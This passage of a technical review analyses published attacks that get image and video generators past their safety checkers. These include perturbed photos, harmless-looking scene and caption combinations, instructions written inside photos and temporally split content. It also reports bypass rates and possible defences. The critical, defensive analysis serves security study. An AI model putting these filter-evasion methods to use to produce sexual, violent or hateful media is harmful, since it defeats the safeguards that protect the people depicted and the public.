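The attacker measures both in the surrogate encoder's space. Shi and colleagues argue that well-trained models arrange concepts in similar ways, so a picture shifted away from nudity in one model's space should also lie further from nudity in another's. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee the picture will cross an unknown threshold.

The tests of Mirage used three checkers, and the attacker knew more about one than about the other two. Mirage takes its list of concepts to avoid from Stable Diffusion's own checker, which Rando and colleagues had reverse-engineered. The attacker therefore knows what that checker screens for, but doesn't know its scores or use its thresholds. The other two, NudeNet and a classifier that labels whole pictures, are a fairer test of whether the attack works without knowledge of the checker.

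Shi and colleagues then enabled the parts of the attack one after another on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They used 100 written descriptions as text targets and 200 unsafe pictures as image targets. The table gives the bypass rates.

| Target | Safety checker | Pull towards the target only | Pull and push, no repeated queries | Pull and push, with repeated queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Stable Diffusion's own | 43% | 63% | 100% |
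| Text | Classifier | 20% | 40% | 90% |
| Text | NudeNet | 14% | 39% | 96% |
| Image | Stable Diffusion's own | 4.5% | 7.5% | 80% |
| Image | Classifier | 0.5% | 0.5% | 18.5% |
| Image | NudeNet | 2.0% | 1.5% | 43.5% |

With text targets, the shift away from filtered concepts added 20 to 25 percentage points to the bypass rate on all three checkers. The list of concepts came from only one of them, so this is good evidence that the shift transfers to other checkers. Between two-fifths and two-thirds of the eventual bypasses needed no repeated queries.

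Image targets give almost the opposite result. Without repeated queries, 15 of the 200 pictures got past Stable Diffusion's checker, one got past the classifier and three got past NudeNet. With repeated queries, 160, 37 and 87 did. Transfer alone produced about 9% of the eventual bypasses on the first checker and about 3% on each of the others. The comparison by Chen and colleagues suggests that this is because image targets give better-formed bodies, which are easier to detect.

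### Searching, or just trying again

In the query stage, Mirage resubmits the picture with further small changes and learns only whether the system blocked the result. The bypass rate counts a success within 20 queries. Some of the improvement could come simply from having more chances, since fresh random noise may let the same input through on one attempt and not on another. If every attempt had an independent 7.5% chance of getting past Stable Diffusion's checker, the chance of at least one success in 20 would be

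$$1-(1-0.075)^{20}\approx 79\%.$$

The actual rate was 80%. On the same assumption, the successful cases would need 8.0 attempts on average, and they needed 8.1.

For the other two checkers, the same calculation gives about 10% and 26%, well below the actual 18.5% and 43.5%. But their starting rates are based on one and three successes out of 200. If the true rates were about 1% and 3%, repetition alone could explain these results too.

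The extra changes may still help. The paper doesn't say whether the noise differed between attempts, and if some pictures are much harder to get through than others, repetition would help less than the formula suggests. Resubmitting the same picture unchanged would distinguish the two explanations, but the ablation doesn't include that test. Either way, suspending accounts after a few blocked results would prevent most of the attack's successes with image targets on this model. It would be much less effective against text targets, where successful attacks needed only two to four queries on average.

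The push away from filtered concepts also seems to help with image targets, though the first attempts are too few to show it. Shi and colleagues also ran Chen and colleagues' attack with repeated queries but without the push. Its bypass rates were 54.5%, 4.0% and 23.5%, compared with Mirage's 80%, 18.5% and 43.5%. Most successes depend on repeated attempts, but transfer appears to improve the odds of each attempt, so I don't think the ablation shows that transfer is irrelevant for image targets.

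Some pictures that get through do not show what the attacker wanted. Attack success was measured by similarity in CLIP's embedding space. With text targets, the success rates on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were 84%, 80% and 84%, somewhat below the bypass rates. With image targets, the success and bypass rates were nearly the same.

The attack needed far fewer queries on two other generators. On SDXL, every image target got past Stable Diffusion's checker in an average of 1.16 queries, so at least 84% succeeded on the first query. The classifier still stopped 72% of the image targets on SDXL, many more than the other two checkers did. On Kandinsky 2.2, another open image generator, all image targets got past all three checkers in about one query each, but only 64% to 82% of them counted as attack successes. Some of those pictures may have got through because the unwanted content was unclear. Shi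 and colleagues ran the full ablation only on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where repeated queries mattered most.

### How different was the surrogate?

Mirage has to transfer twice. The perturbation must first work on the generator's image encoder as well as on the surrogate, and the resulting picture must then get past the checker. If the surrogate and the generator use the same encoder, the first step requires almost no transfer.

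Shi and colleagues used a public CLIP encoder, ViT-H/14, as the surrogate. Ye and colleagues built their adapter for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on an encoder of the same design, and Chen and colleagues list it for the adapters they tested on that model. The Mirage paper doesn't say whether the surrogate and the adapter's encoder had identical weights, but they probably did. If so, the attacker effectively had white-box access to the part of the system that encodes the input image. The ablation mostly measures whether the attack gets past an unknown checker, and provides little evidence about generators with an unknown encoder.

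The encoder attacked on SDXL is less clear, because Shi and colleagues don't say which adapter they used. Some public SDXL adapters use ViT-H/14, and another uses a larger encoder, ViT-G. Chen and colleagues tested mismatched encoders by using ViT-H/14 to prepare pictures for the adapter with ViT-G. NudeNet detected nudity in at most 3.0% of the outputs, even though they allowed a perturbation twice as large as in their main experiments. Mirage's attack success rate on SDXL was 96% for text targets and 98% for image targets against Stable Diffusion's checker. Rates that high would be surprising with mismatched encoders, so the target was probably an adapter with ViT-H/14. For Kandinsky, Shi and colleagues switched to a larger surrogate, ViT-bigG/14. They don't report which encoder Kandinsky uses, but the attack succeeded in about one query, which again suggests a close match.

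A provider could make the attack harder by keeping its encoder private, but this would not be a dependable defence. When Chen and colleagues prepared the pictures on a version of ViT-H/14 trained to resist perturbations, the share of outputs with nudity rose to as much as 32.9% on the mismatched SDXL adapter and 36.4% on Kolors, compared with up to 3.9% for the ordinary surrogate. These rates are still well below those with a matching encoder. Shi and colleagues say that finding a good surrogate for a fully proprietary system remains difficult, and the 3% direct transfer to Titan supports this.

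The Mirage paper shows only one video example, two frames from a short clip with unwanted content that came from an altered input image. It reports no success rate for video, and it attributes the clip to SDXL, an image model, without naming a video generator. The attack could plausibly work on Wan because Wan has a CLIP image encoder. But Wan also uses the input image as the first frame, and a faint perturbation would barely change how that frame looks.

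## Requests that are harmful only when text, image and motion are combined

The attacks so far all hide something behind odd wording or inside an altered photo. Filters can also fail when nothing is hidden, because each part of a request can be harmless while the combination is harmful. A picture of a thinly frozen lake and the words "safe for skating" are harmless separately, but putting those words on a signpost in the picture could get someone killed. A prompt filter that checks for forbidden words misses this, as does a safety checker that checks images for nudity or blood, because the request contains none of these.

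### Harmless scenes with harmless writing in them

*Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2024) measured how often image generators produce such pictures. "Pragmatic" refers to pragmatics, the study of how context changes what words mean. The tests use no input image. The prompt openly asks for a scene with some writing in it, and the model combines the two only in the output.

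The researchers had GPT-4 write the requests, which covered hate speech, physical harm, fraud and pornography. They discarded any whose scene or writing was unsafe by itself and kept the strongest 1,400. They then tried these on nine image generators and had GPT-4o judge the results. The share of unsafe pictures ranged from 7.4% for SLD, which removes concepts by steering sampling, to 69.1% for an open model called OpenDalle. These figures are rough, because GPT-4o agreed with human labels on only 74.3% of a test sample.

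In a 2024 result, the attack succeeded on 68.2% of the DALL·E 3 pictures that OpenAI's filters let through. About 77% got through, so the attack succeeded in roughly $0.769 \times 0.682 \approx 52\%$ of all attempts.

A model's rate of unsafe pictures depends closely on how well it renders writing. Ranking the nine models by that rate gives almost the same order as ranking them by how often they got at least part of the writing right, with only two pairs of neighbours swapped. SLD came last in both rankings. It got at least part of the writing right 3.3% of the time, compared with 50.4% for DALL·E 3. Liu and colleagues therefore attribute SLD's low rate of unsafe pictures mainly to illegible writing, which is poor protection because developers are trying to make models write better.

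The test of prompt filters paired each unsafe request with four harmless variants, made by removing or replacing either the scene or the writing. Because four-fifths of the test prompts were safe, a filter that let everything through would have been right 80% of the time. Word lists from Midjourney and Leonardo.Ai were right 79% to 80% of the time, and OpenAI's moderation service 77% to 80%. Accuracy is a crude measure here, because a filter that blocks one safe request for every unsafe one it catches also scores 80%. Still, none of these filters was noticeably more accurate than having no filter. GPT-4o recognised 73% of the unsafe pictures in the hand-labelled sample, which is some reason to prefer moderation that reads text and image together.

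Liu and colleagues also tried 44 of the hate-speech requests on three online services in 2024, with two pictures per request. Midjourney rejected none, Runway's Gen-2 rejected 4.5% and Leonardo.Ai rejected 11.4%. With rejections counted as failures, the attack succeeded about 24% of the time on Midjourney and about 35% on each of the other two.

Cleaner training data would probably not help much. In a sample of 1,000 captioned images from LAION, a public training set, 1.6% were already harmful in this way, but Liu and colleagues accept that the problem would remain even if none were. A model that can draw most scenes and most sentences can still combine a harmless scene with a harmless sentence to make a harmful image.

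### Dividing one request between prompt and image

An attacker can also divide a request between the prompt and an input image, as in *MPDA* (Peng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). A language model separates the harmless parts of an unsafe request from the harmful ones, and the generator turns the harmless parts into a base image. A milder wording of the harmful parts then guides an edit of that image.

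A filter is weaker when it sees only part of a request, because it has less information to judge by. Peng and colleagues tested this with Llama Guard, a safety classifier for text, which flagged far fewer requests when it judged their parts separately.

The reported average bypass rate is 93% over four generators, but one of them, Stable Diffusion 3.5, had no filter and let everything through. Without it, the average is about 91%. The most informative results come from Midjourney v7 in 2025, which was tested with both the full attack and a version that reworded the whole request and used no image. Adding the image raised the bypass rate from 82% to 92% for violent content and from 43% to 83% for sexual content.

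The pictures that got through were less often unsafe when the attack used an image, perhaps because the model lost some details when it had to follow two inputs. Multiplying the bypass rate by the share of unsafe pictures gives a success rate that allows a fairer comparison. For sexual content, this rate rose from 23% to 36% according to one classifier (MHSC) and from 35% to 61% according to another (XCloud). (The comparison table appears to swap the two classifiers' names, so I have followed the main results.) For violence, it rose from 62% to 68% according to one classifier and stayed at 72% according to the other. Splitting the request between text and image therefore helped mainly where Midjourney's filter was strict.

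MPDA fits this category less well than the frozen lake example, because its prompt still contains the harmful part of the request, in milder words. The base image provides context that leads the generator to interpret those words as the attacker intended.

### What motion adds

An image-to-video generator has to fill in most of what it shows. The photo fixes the first frame and the prompt may describe only a simple action, so the model generates a plausible course of events while keeping the subject recognisable. If the photo shows a cat beside a glass at the edge of a table and the prompt asks for the cat to stretch, the clip may well end with broken glass, which appeared in neither input.

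A safety checker that examines the right frames of a finished clip can detect content that an input filter can't, because that content doesn't exist until the video is generated. But sometimes no single frame is enough. A frame of someone walking away with a bag looks harmless unless earlier frames showed somebody else putting the bag down. To recognise the theft, the checker has to follow the order of events.

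Three papers published between December 2025 and August 2026 describe attacks on image-to-video generators. The first focuses on how the text and image inputs work together, the second on writing inside the photo, and the third on time.

### Changing both inputs of a video generator

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue in *RunawayEvil* that attacks on a single input miss many of the failures possible when a model uses both an image and a text prompt. Their system uses language models to choose a strategy, edit the photo and rewrite the prompt to match. It repeats the process with feedback until a judge classifies the clip as unsafe or the system reaches a limit.

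Wang and colleagues tested the attack on four open models (Open-Sora 2.0, CogVideoX, Wan 2.2 and DynamiCrafter), though the abstract calls them commercial. They started from 200 everyday photos with captions from COCO, a standard image collection. The attack succeeded 81% to 93% of the time, depending on the model and on which of three automated judges (Qwen-VL, LLaVA-Next or Gemma 3) assessed the clips. The paper reports no refusal rates and doesn't mention installing a filter in front of the models, so the results probably measure how readily the models depict unsafe content and provide little evidence about getting past a service's filters.

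In a smaller comparison on two of the models, changing only the prompt succeeded 51.2% of the time and changing only the photo 47.8%. If these were independent chances, at least one of them would succeed in

$$1-(1-0.512)(1-0.478)\approx 74.5\%$$

of cases. Changing both, but planning the changes separately, reached 79.7%, and coordinating them reached 87.2%. Most of the benefit of using both inputs is thus about what one would expect from having two ways to succeed, and the combination itself adds perhaps 5 to 13 percentage points.

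Feedback mattered more. A single coordinated attempt succeeded 46% of the time on average, and ten steps without feedback succeeded 67%. As with Mirage's repeated queries, a service could remove much of the attack's advantage by limiting attempts.

### Instructions inside the picture

Recent video generators may treat writing or simple marks in a photo as directions for the clip, and people use this deliberately to control motion. *VII* (Zheng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), short for "visual instruction injection", exploits the fact that a filter may inspect the photo only for unsafe scenes. The attack moves a mildly worded version of the request into the photo and leaves a bland prompt that refers to it.

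The tests covered four commercial services, and the results were published in February 2026. The table averages results over sexual content, violence, hate and illegal activity, using ordinary COCO photos. "Plain request" means an openly unsafe prompt paired with a harmless photo. Where a cell has two success rates, the first comes from a set of image classifiers and the second from GPT-5.2. The classifiers counted a clip as unsafe if any of them flagged any sampled frame.

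| Service, as tested for the February 2026 paper | Plain request: refused | Plain request: succeeded | VII: refused | VII: succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 2.5 Turbo | 3.0% | 36.0% / 25.5% | 1.0% | 81.5% / 86.5% |
| Seedance 1.5 Pro | 11.0% | 34.5% / 22.5% | 0.0% | 51.0% / 52.5% |
| Veo 3.1 | 57.0% | 24.5% / 19.0% | 21.5% | 53.0% / 57.5% |
| PixVerse V5 | 30.0% | 29.0% / 17.0% | 0.0% | 83.5% / 86.0% |

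Zheng and colleagues describe the refusal rates as near zero, which is true of three services but not of Veo. For sexual content, Veo refused every plain request and 60% of those using VII, and the attack succeeded in 12% to 14% of cases. On a second dataset, built from synthetic images, Veo's average refusal rate under attack was 37.5%.

Kling refused only 3% of plain requests, but most of the clips it returned were safe. VII could therefore gain almost nothing by avoiding refusals, yet it still more than doubled the success rate. Kling seems to have followed directions in the photo more closely than the same idea in a prompt. On Veo, VII raised the share of requests accepted from 43% to 78.5%. It also raised the share of accepted requests that produced unsafe clips, from 57% to 68% by the classifiers and from 44% to 73% by GPT-5.2.

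In one variant of the attack, the researchers kept the marks in the photo but moved the wording back into the prompt. The refusal rate rose from 21.5% to 47.5% on Veo and from 0% to 11% on Seedance. The wording was identical, so these services evidently screened it more strictly in a prompt than in a picture.

Veo did, however, refuse 44.5% of the time when the photo contained the original, openly unsafe request, so it must have either read the writing or checked the finished clip. PixVerse refused none of these, although it had refused 30% of the same requests when they were given as prompts.

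Telling the model to ignore anything written on the photo barely helped. The attack's success rate fell from 83.5% to 81.0% on PixVerse and from 81.5% to 75.0% on Kling.

### Harm that builds up over time

In VII's clips, the harm usually appears in later frames that are unsafe by themselves. *TempJail* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) goes further, claiming that a sequence can convey an unsafe meaning even when each frame is acceptable. Its simplest example is an offensive word whose letters appear in different frames.

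TempJail gives the generator a starting photo that carries hints of the unwanted content and a prompt that describes, in neutral terms, how the scene develops. It slightly alters the photo to hide those hints, so unlike VII, it relies partly on a perturbation.

Lu and colleagues took 700 requests from T2VSafetyBench, a 2024 benchmark for text-to-video generators that covers 14 kinds of unsafe content. Their results, published in August 2026, show average success rates, as judged by GPT-5.2, of 63.4% on Kling, 58.6% on Seedance, 62.6% on Veo and 65.5% on PixVerse. Human judges gave nearly the same averages. The paper gives no version numbers, test dates or refusal rates, so readers can't tell which releases were tested or how often a filter blocked a request.

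Success rates were 8.5% to 34% for pornography and 66.5% to 75.5% for violence. They were highest, at 81.5% to 91.5%, in three categories that concern change over time, such as harmful sequences of actions.

This is weaker evidence for the claim about time than it looks, because older attacks also did better than usual on sequences of actions. If TempJail's strength came mainly from exploiting time, its lead over the best older attack should be much larger in that category than in others. Averaged over the four services, the lead was 27 percentage points for sequences of actions, 26 for illegal activities, 22 for violence and 15 for gore, so the advantage is hardly specific to requests about time.

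Describing how the scene develops helps the attack. Lu and colleagues tested two simplified prompts, and the one that kept the order of events succeeded 37% to 42% of the time, compared with 14% to 20% for the one that dropped it.

Neither comparison shows that the individual frames were harmless. To find out, a judge would have to assess the frames of each clip separately, out of order, and then the whole clip. A blow or a wound is visible in a single frame, so many of the successes in the violence and gore categories probably don't need a sequence. The split word shows that harmless frames can form a harmful clip, but the published rates don't measure how often this happens.

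Lu and colleagues also re-ran VII, so the two papers can be roughly compared. The table shows success rates for violence only. The February figures are based on GPT-5.2's scores, and the August figures average scores from GPT-5.2 and human judges.

| Service | VII, February 2026, COCO photos | VII, February 2026, synthetic images | VII as re-run, August 2026 | TempJail, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
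| Kling | 96% | 88% | 47% | 75% |
| Seedance | 74% | 76% | 50% | 72% |
| Veo | 88% | 62% | 45% | 67% |
| PixVerse | 98% | 84% | 54% | 72% |

VII did much worse in the second paper on every service. The providers may have improved their filters, but the two teams also used different requests and images, and perhaps different versions of the services. Researchers also have less reason to tune a competitor's attack carefully than their own. Any of these could explain a gap of this size, so we can't tell from the table whether the services became safer between February and August.

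### Do attacks on image generators also work on video?

Wang and colleagues provide the only direct test in these papers of whether image attacks transfer to video. On the four open video models, they ran three attacks that reword prompts for image generators: SneakyPrompt, PGJ and DACA. The last two use a language model to do the rewording. On COCO, the three attacks succeeded 6.5% to 47% of the time, far less often than RunawayEvil. Wang and colleagues conclude that such attacks transfer poorly because they follow fixed patterns and change only one input.

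On a second dataset, MM-SafetyBench, the same three attacks succeeded 78% to 87% of the time on the same models, and RunawayEvil led by only about nine percentage points on average. The attacks' reliance on fixed patterns and a single input can't explain these results. The likelier reason is that MM-SafetyBench consists of risky requests. Attacks such as SneakyPrompt work by disguising a forbidden request, and an ordinary COCO caption contains nothing to disguise.

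The same caution applies to the high rates. There are no results for the unaltered MM-SafetyBench requests, so the models might have produced most of these clips anyway, especially if no filter was in place. The rates also depend on which model judges the output. DACA's success rate against Wan on COCO was 11% according to Qwen-VL and 41% according to LLaVA-Next.

Results from T2VSafetyBench don't settle the question. According to Wang and colleagues, the benchmark combines existing collections of unsafe prompts with prompts written by GPT-4 and several jailbreak techniques. When Lu and colleagues used it as a baseline on the four commercial services, its prompts succeeded between 18% and 43% of the time, depending on the service and the kind of content. They don't break these rates down by technique, and the other prompt-only attacks in their comparison were designed for video.

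There is better evidence for an attack already used against image editors, which puts the written request in the picture. Zheng and colleagues tested its simplest form, leaving the unsafe wording unchanged and adding no marks. As scored by GPT-5.2, the attack succeeded on COCO photos 50% of the time on Kling, 38% on Seedance, 43% on Veo and 32% on PixVerse. Each rate was 15 to 25 percentage points higher than when the same request was given as a text prompt. Unlike the tests of reworded prompts, this one included plain requests for comparison and used services with working filters, so the weakness does seem to exist in both image and video generators.

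## The first image-to-video transfer: fooling video classifiers with image models

A perturbation seems less likely than writing in a photo to carry over from image models to video models, because an attacker computes the perturbation from the gradients of one particular model. *Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks from Images to Videos* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gave the first evidence that a perturbation made on an image model can also disturb a video model. The attack targeted video classifiers, which name the action in an existing clip, such as "eating cake", rather than video generators. It succeeded if the classifier named the wrong action.

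Earlier attacks transferred between image models or between video models. Using an image model to attack a video model adds two difficulties. First, an image model processes one picture at a time, so it has no information about motion. Second, the usual attack raises the model's error on the correct label, but models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, have labels for objects but not for most actions.

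### Perturbing one frame at a time

Wei and colleagues' Image To Video attack needs no labels because it targets features, the arrays of numbers that each layer of a network computes from a picture. The attack takes the $i$-th frame of a clip, $x^i$, and computes its features $g_l(x^i)$ at an intermediate layer $l$ of an ImageNet model $g$. It then looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that makes the altered frame's features as unlike the original ones as possible:

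$$\min_{\delta}\ \cos\big(g_l(x^i+\delta),\ g_l(x^i)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon.$$

In these experiments, the limit $\epsilon$ was 16 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. The attacker does this for each frame separately, then puts the frames back in order and submits the clip to the video classifier. The attacker uses neither that classifier nor the clip's label to alter the frames.

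In a simplified example, the features are two numbers, and the classifier scores a label by multiplying each feature by the label's corresponding weight and adding the products. The clean features are $(1, 0)$. The true label has weights $(1, 0)$ and scores 1, while a rival label with weights $(0.6, 0.8)$ scores 0.6. The attack changes the features to $(0.2, 0.98)$, which have a cosine similarity of about 0.2 to the clean ones. The true label now scores 0.2 and the rival scores $0.6\times0.2+0.8\times0.98\approx0.90$, so the classifier picks the rival.

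The attack lowers the true label's score because training aligns that label's weights with the features of its clips. The attack doesn't control which label wins instead. Features of $(0.2, -0.98)$ would satisfy the objective equally well, but the rival label would then score about $-0.66$. The attack would succeed only if some third label scored more than 0.2, which often happens when there are hundreds of labels.

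The example uses the last features before the labels. In practice, Wei and colleagues got better results from the middle layers than from the first or last ones. They also made an ensemble version, which adds up the similarities over $N$ image models so that the perturbation depends less on the peculiarities of any one of them:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{n=1}^{N}\cos\big(g^n_l(x^i+\delta),\ g^n_l(x^i)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon.$$

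### How often the classifiers were wrong

The targets were six video classifiers, two sizes each of three designs (Non-local, SlowFast and TPN). Wei and colleagues trained them on Kinetics-400, which has about 240,000 clips of 400 actions, and fine-tuned them for UCF-101, which has 13,320 clips of 101 actions. The test used one clip per action, and only clips that all the classifiers had labelled correctly before the attack. The table gives the average success rate over the six classifiers.

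| Image model used as surrogate | Kinetics-400 | UCF-101 |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 58.2% | 42.7% |
| SqueezeNet | 54.3% | 38.6% |
| VGG-16 | 55.3% | 35.8% |
| ResNet-101 | 75.0% | 62.0% |
| All four (ensemble) | 77.88% | 65.68% |

The paper's abstract attributes the rates in the last row to the Image To Video attack in general, but only the ensemble reached them. ResNet-101 alone came close, trailing the ensemble by about four clips out of 101 on UCF-101, and it did better than the ensemble against the larger TPN classifier on both datasets.

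ResNet-101 probably did so well because all six video classifiers use a 3D version of ResNet. An ordinary convolutional layer slides small filters across a picture, and a 3D one also slides them across several neighbouring frames. Many of the patterns these filters detect, such as edges and textures, will be the same in both. So although the attacker had no access to the targets, the best surrogate was similar to them in design. The other three image models are also convolutional but differ more from the targets, and attacks made with them transferred noticeably less well.

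An attacker with a video classifier does not necessarily do better than one with only image models. In the supplement to the 2022 conference version, Wei and colleagues prepared ten existing attacks on one video classifier and tested them on classifiers of the other designs. On Kinetics-400, the attacks succeeded between 7% and 63% of the time. With an extra step to improve transfer, they beat the image ensemble only when they were prepared on TPN-101 and the clips came from Kinetics-400. Wei and colleagues suggest that Kinetics clips contain more motion and that TPN-101 captures motion better, so perturbations made on TPN-101 can exploit something that image models lack.

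### Are the features really shared?

Wei and colleagues attribute the transfer to similar features in image and video models. They compared the models' intermediate features on 400 randomly chosen Kinetics clips and described them as similar "to a certain extent". In the supplement, the cosine similarities for the deeper blocks of the video models are only 0.07 to 0.38 on unaltered clips. These numbers are hard to interpret without a comparison to unrelated or untrained networks. They may also understate the similarity, since two networks can detect the same pattern but record it at different positions in their feature arrays.

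A second measurement tracked the features during the attack. As the image model's features moved away from their original values, so did the video model's. In the supplement, the correlation between the two trends was 0.92 to 0.99 for the SlowFast and TPN classifiers. This fits the explanation, but two quantities that change steadily in the same direction will correlate strongly even if one changes much less than the other, so the success rates are better evidence that the models have something in common.

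Those rates also show that an attacker can do a lot of damage without modelling motion. A video classifier can often compensate for one corrupted frame by using its neighbours, but this attack corrupts every frame. Many actions can also be recognised largely from cues in a still picture, such as a basketball court or a cake on a plate. Damaging those cues may be enough to change the label even if the movement remains intact.

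The original attack works frame by frame. In 2023, Wang, Guo and Wang objected in *Global-Local Characteristic Excited Cross-Modal Attacks from Images to Videos* that it treats a video as "an orderless image set". They found that image models and a video classifier give similar measurements of how alike neighbouring frames are, with average correlations of 0.91 to 0.997. An attacker can therefore use an image model to disrupt the similarity between frames too.

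In *Breaking Temporal Consistency*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2023) did this with a single perturbation, made from ImageNet photos alone and meant to work on any clip. Their attack, which pushes the features of neighbouring frames apart, had an average success rate of 79.3% on Kinetics-400 and 52.0% on UCF-101, compared with 65.9% and 30.5% for a reusable version of Wei and colleagues' attack. Some of the gain may come from random noise they added during optimisation.

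The success rates are probably too high, because they seem to include clips that the classifiers already got wrong. TPN-101 mislabelled 6.4% of unaltered UCF-101 clips, and the weakest attacks in the paper had success rates of 5.5% to 6.9% against it. On Kinetics-400, the average error rate without any attack was about 29%.

### Giving an image model some sense of motion

Naseer, Mahmood and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Using Dynamic Cues*, tried to add the missing motion information to the surrogate. They left a pretrained image model unchanged and trained a small module that turns each frame of a clip into one additional input vector, which they call a temporal prompt, although it contains no words. The module learns relations between frames by training to recognise actions in labelled clips, so the attacker can compute gradients that depend on the whole clip.

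The three main surrogates were transformers with the same architecture, but DeiT-B was trained on labelled photos, DINO on unlabelled photos, and CLIP on captioned photos. The targets included TimeSformer, a video transformer, and ResNet3D, a convolutional video classifier. The table gives the targets' accuracy on Kinetics-400 under the most effective of the four attack methods tested with the temporal prompts, so lower accuracy means a more effective attack.

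| Surrogate | Target | No attack | Attack without temporal prompts | Attack with temporal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | TimeSformer | 75.6% | 51.8% | 35.8% |
| DeiT-B | TimeSformer | 75.6% | 57.8% | 40.6% |
| CLIP | TimeSformer | 75.6% | 61.0% | 56.7% |
| DINO | ResNet3D | 60.5% | 27.6% | 18.3% |
| DeiT-B | ResNet3D | 60.5% | 30.5% | 21.5% |
| CLIP | ResNet3D | 60.5% | 32.8% | 31.5% |

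These results complicate the idea that attacks transfer because the models have similar convolutional designs. The surrogates were all transformers, yet their attacks fooled the convolutional target more often than the transformer one. With DINO and the temporal prompts, at least half of TimeSformer's correct labels became wrong, compared with more than two-thirds of ResNet3D's. A shared design may help, as it did for ResNet-101, but attacks can transfer without it.

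Training clearly matters as well. With the temporal prompts, CLIP was the best of the three at recognising actions (67.3% accuracy on Kinetics-400, compared with 57.4% for DINO), but it was the worst surrogate. An attacker therefore can't expect the most capable image model to produce the perturbations that transfer best.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from motion, because the attack with temporal prompts also used the correct action labels. The attack without these prompts used no labels and only pushed the image features away from their original values, much as Wei and colleagues had done. In the main experiments, the attacker also had the target's training data, a large advantage over someone who has only a public image model.

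### From labels to answers

Video language models answer written questions about a clip, so an attack on them has to do more than change one label from a fixed list. *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) attacks four open models of this kind, with BLIP-2, a language model that accepts still images, as the surrogate.

Such models have an encoder that turns frames into features and a projector that converts the features into a form the language model can use. The attack pushes the outputs of both away from their original values. It also pushes the projector's output away from a caption that contains the correct answer. The attacker doesn't know which frames the target will sample, so the method computes perturbations for some frames and copies them to the frames in between.

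On the question set MSVD-QA, the attack succeeded 57.98% of the time on average, compared with 35.80% for Wei and colleagues' method with CLIP as the surrogate. On a second set, MSRVTT-QA, the attack's average success rate is 60.76% in the results table but 58.26% in the abstract. An attempt counted as successful if the model had answered correctly before the attack and GPT-4o-mini judged its new answer to be wrong.

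This measure overstates the effect of weak attacks. One of the older attacks in the comparison counted as successful on 20.7% of the questions that Video-LLaMA had answered correctly, yet the model's overall accuracy rose slightly, from 53.8% to 54.1%. Evidently about as many wrong answers had become right. Accuracy is a clearer measure. Wei and colleagues' frame-by-frame attack, which had worked so well on classifiers, lowered average accuracy across the four models only from 56% to 48%, while the new attack lowered it to 27%.

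The new attack worked best on VideoChat and Video-LLaMA, with success rates of 63% and 75%, compared with 46% and 48% on the other two models. For those first two, changes in the surrogate's features and the target's features had a correlation of exactly 1, probably because both models reuse BLIP-2's visual components. That would mean the attacker already had part of each target model.

The damage wasn't limited to the questions used in the attack. When the researchers asked for a description of the same clips, VideoChat's average score fell from 54 to 7 out of 100, and LLaVA-NeXT-Video's fell from 62 to 38. They also combined the altered clips with one-character changes to the questions, which raised the success rate to 76.3%. The changed questions alone had succeeded 37.1% of the time, so two independent chances would have given

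$$1-(1-0.371)(1-0.580)\approx 73.6\%.$$

As with RunawayEvil, most of the benefit of altering both inputs came from having two ways to succeed.

### Why a wrong label says little about a generated clip

None of these experiments generated a video. They apply most directly to classifiers that screen uploaded clips, because the uploader can alter every frame beforehand. A video generator's safety checker is harder to attack because it inspects the clip before the user receives it.

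The user of an image-to-video generator normally controls one photo, not a sequence of frames. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, leaving out the copying step, so that some frames stayed clean, reduced the success rate from 58% to 33%. In a generator, the damage could spread because every later frame depends on the photo. But the generator might also remove the perturbation while denoising, or follow the prompt closely enough for the damage not to matter. Classifiers don't denoise or take prompts, so researchers have had to test perturbations on video generators directly.

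ImageNet models may also be poor surrogates for a video autoencoder. Like action classifiers, they learn to recognise what is in a picture and can discard any detail that doesn't help, whereas a video autoencoder has to preserve enough detail to rebuild the frames. Wan also uses CLIP's image encoder, so CLIP's poor results as a surrogate for action classifiers don't show that Wan is safe from perturbations made on CLIP.

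Changing a label is also much easier than protecting a photo or steering a generator. On Kinetics-400, any of 399 wrong labels counts as a success, and a small shift in the scores can be enough. Protecting a photo requires making the generated clip unusable, and steering a generator requires making it produce particular content. Wei and colleagues' objective only moves the features away from where they started, so it provides no target for steering. Even a perturbation with a chosen target can change the label without steering the generated picture, as happened in the query-only experiment on adversarial illusions.

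## What a perturbed photo does inside a video generator

A woman who posts a portrait online can't stop a stranger from uploading it to a video generator and asking for a clip of her undressing. Most of the measured research on perturbed images and video generators tries to make such requests fail. It applies image immunisation to video. The owner alters the photo before posting it, using the same kind of computation an attacker would use.

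The survey *Image-to-Video Diffusion* (2026) credits Gui, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *I2VGuard*, with the first study of this kind of misuse. Their method sums several losses that act at different stages of the photo's processing. One distorts the encoder's output, another disturbs the attention between frames, and a third changes the denoised latent. Later methods mostly focus on one or two of these stages.

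All the results in this section are white-box, meaning the protection was tested on the generator used to prepare it. An owner rarely knows which generator a stranger will use, and the protection usually weakens on other generators. Preparing it also takes a lot of computation. The method in *Immune2V* (Long, Kara and colleagues, 2026) took about 25 minutes per photo on a data-centre GPU, and the one in *I2V-DETACH* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) took about 10 minutes and 62 GB of memory.

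### Through the video autoencoder

The most direct objective would compare the finished video with a ruined one. If $G$ is the generator, $x$ the photo, $\delta$ the perturbation, $c$ the prompt and $V_{\text{target}}$ the ruined video, the owner would solve

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ L\big(G(x+\delta,\,c),\ V_{\text{target}}\big).$$

This needs gradients through every denoising step for every frame. Long and colleagues couldn't fit that in memory even for a clip of 17 frames. Researchers therefore disrupt the computation at an earlier point in the model.

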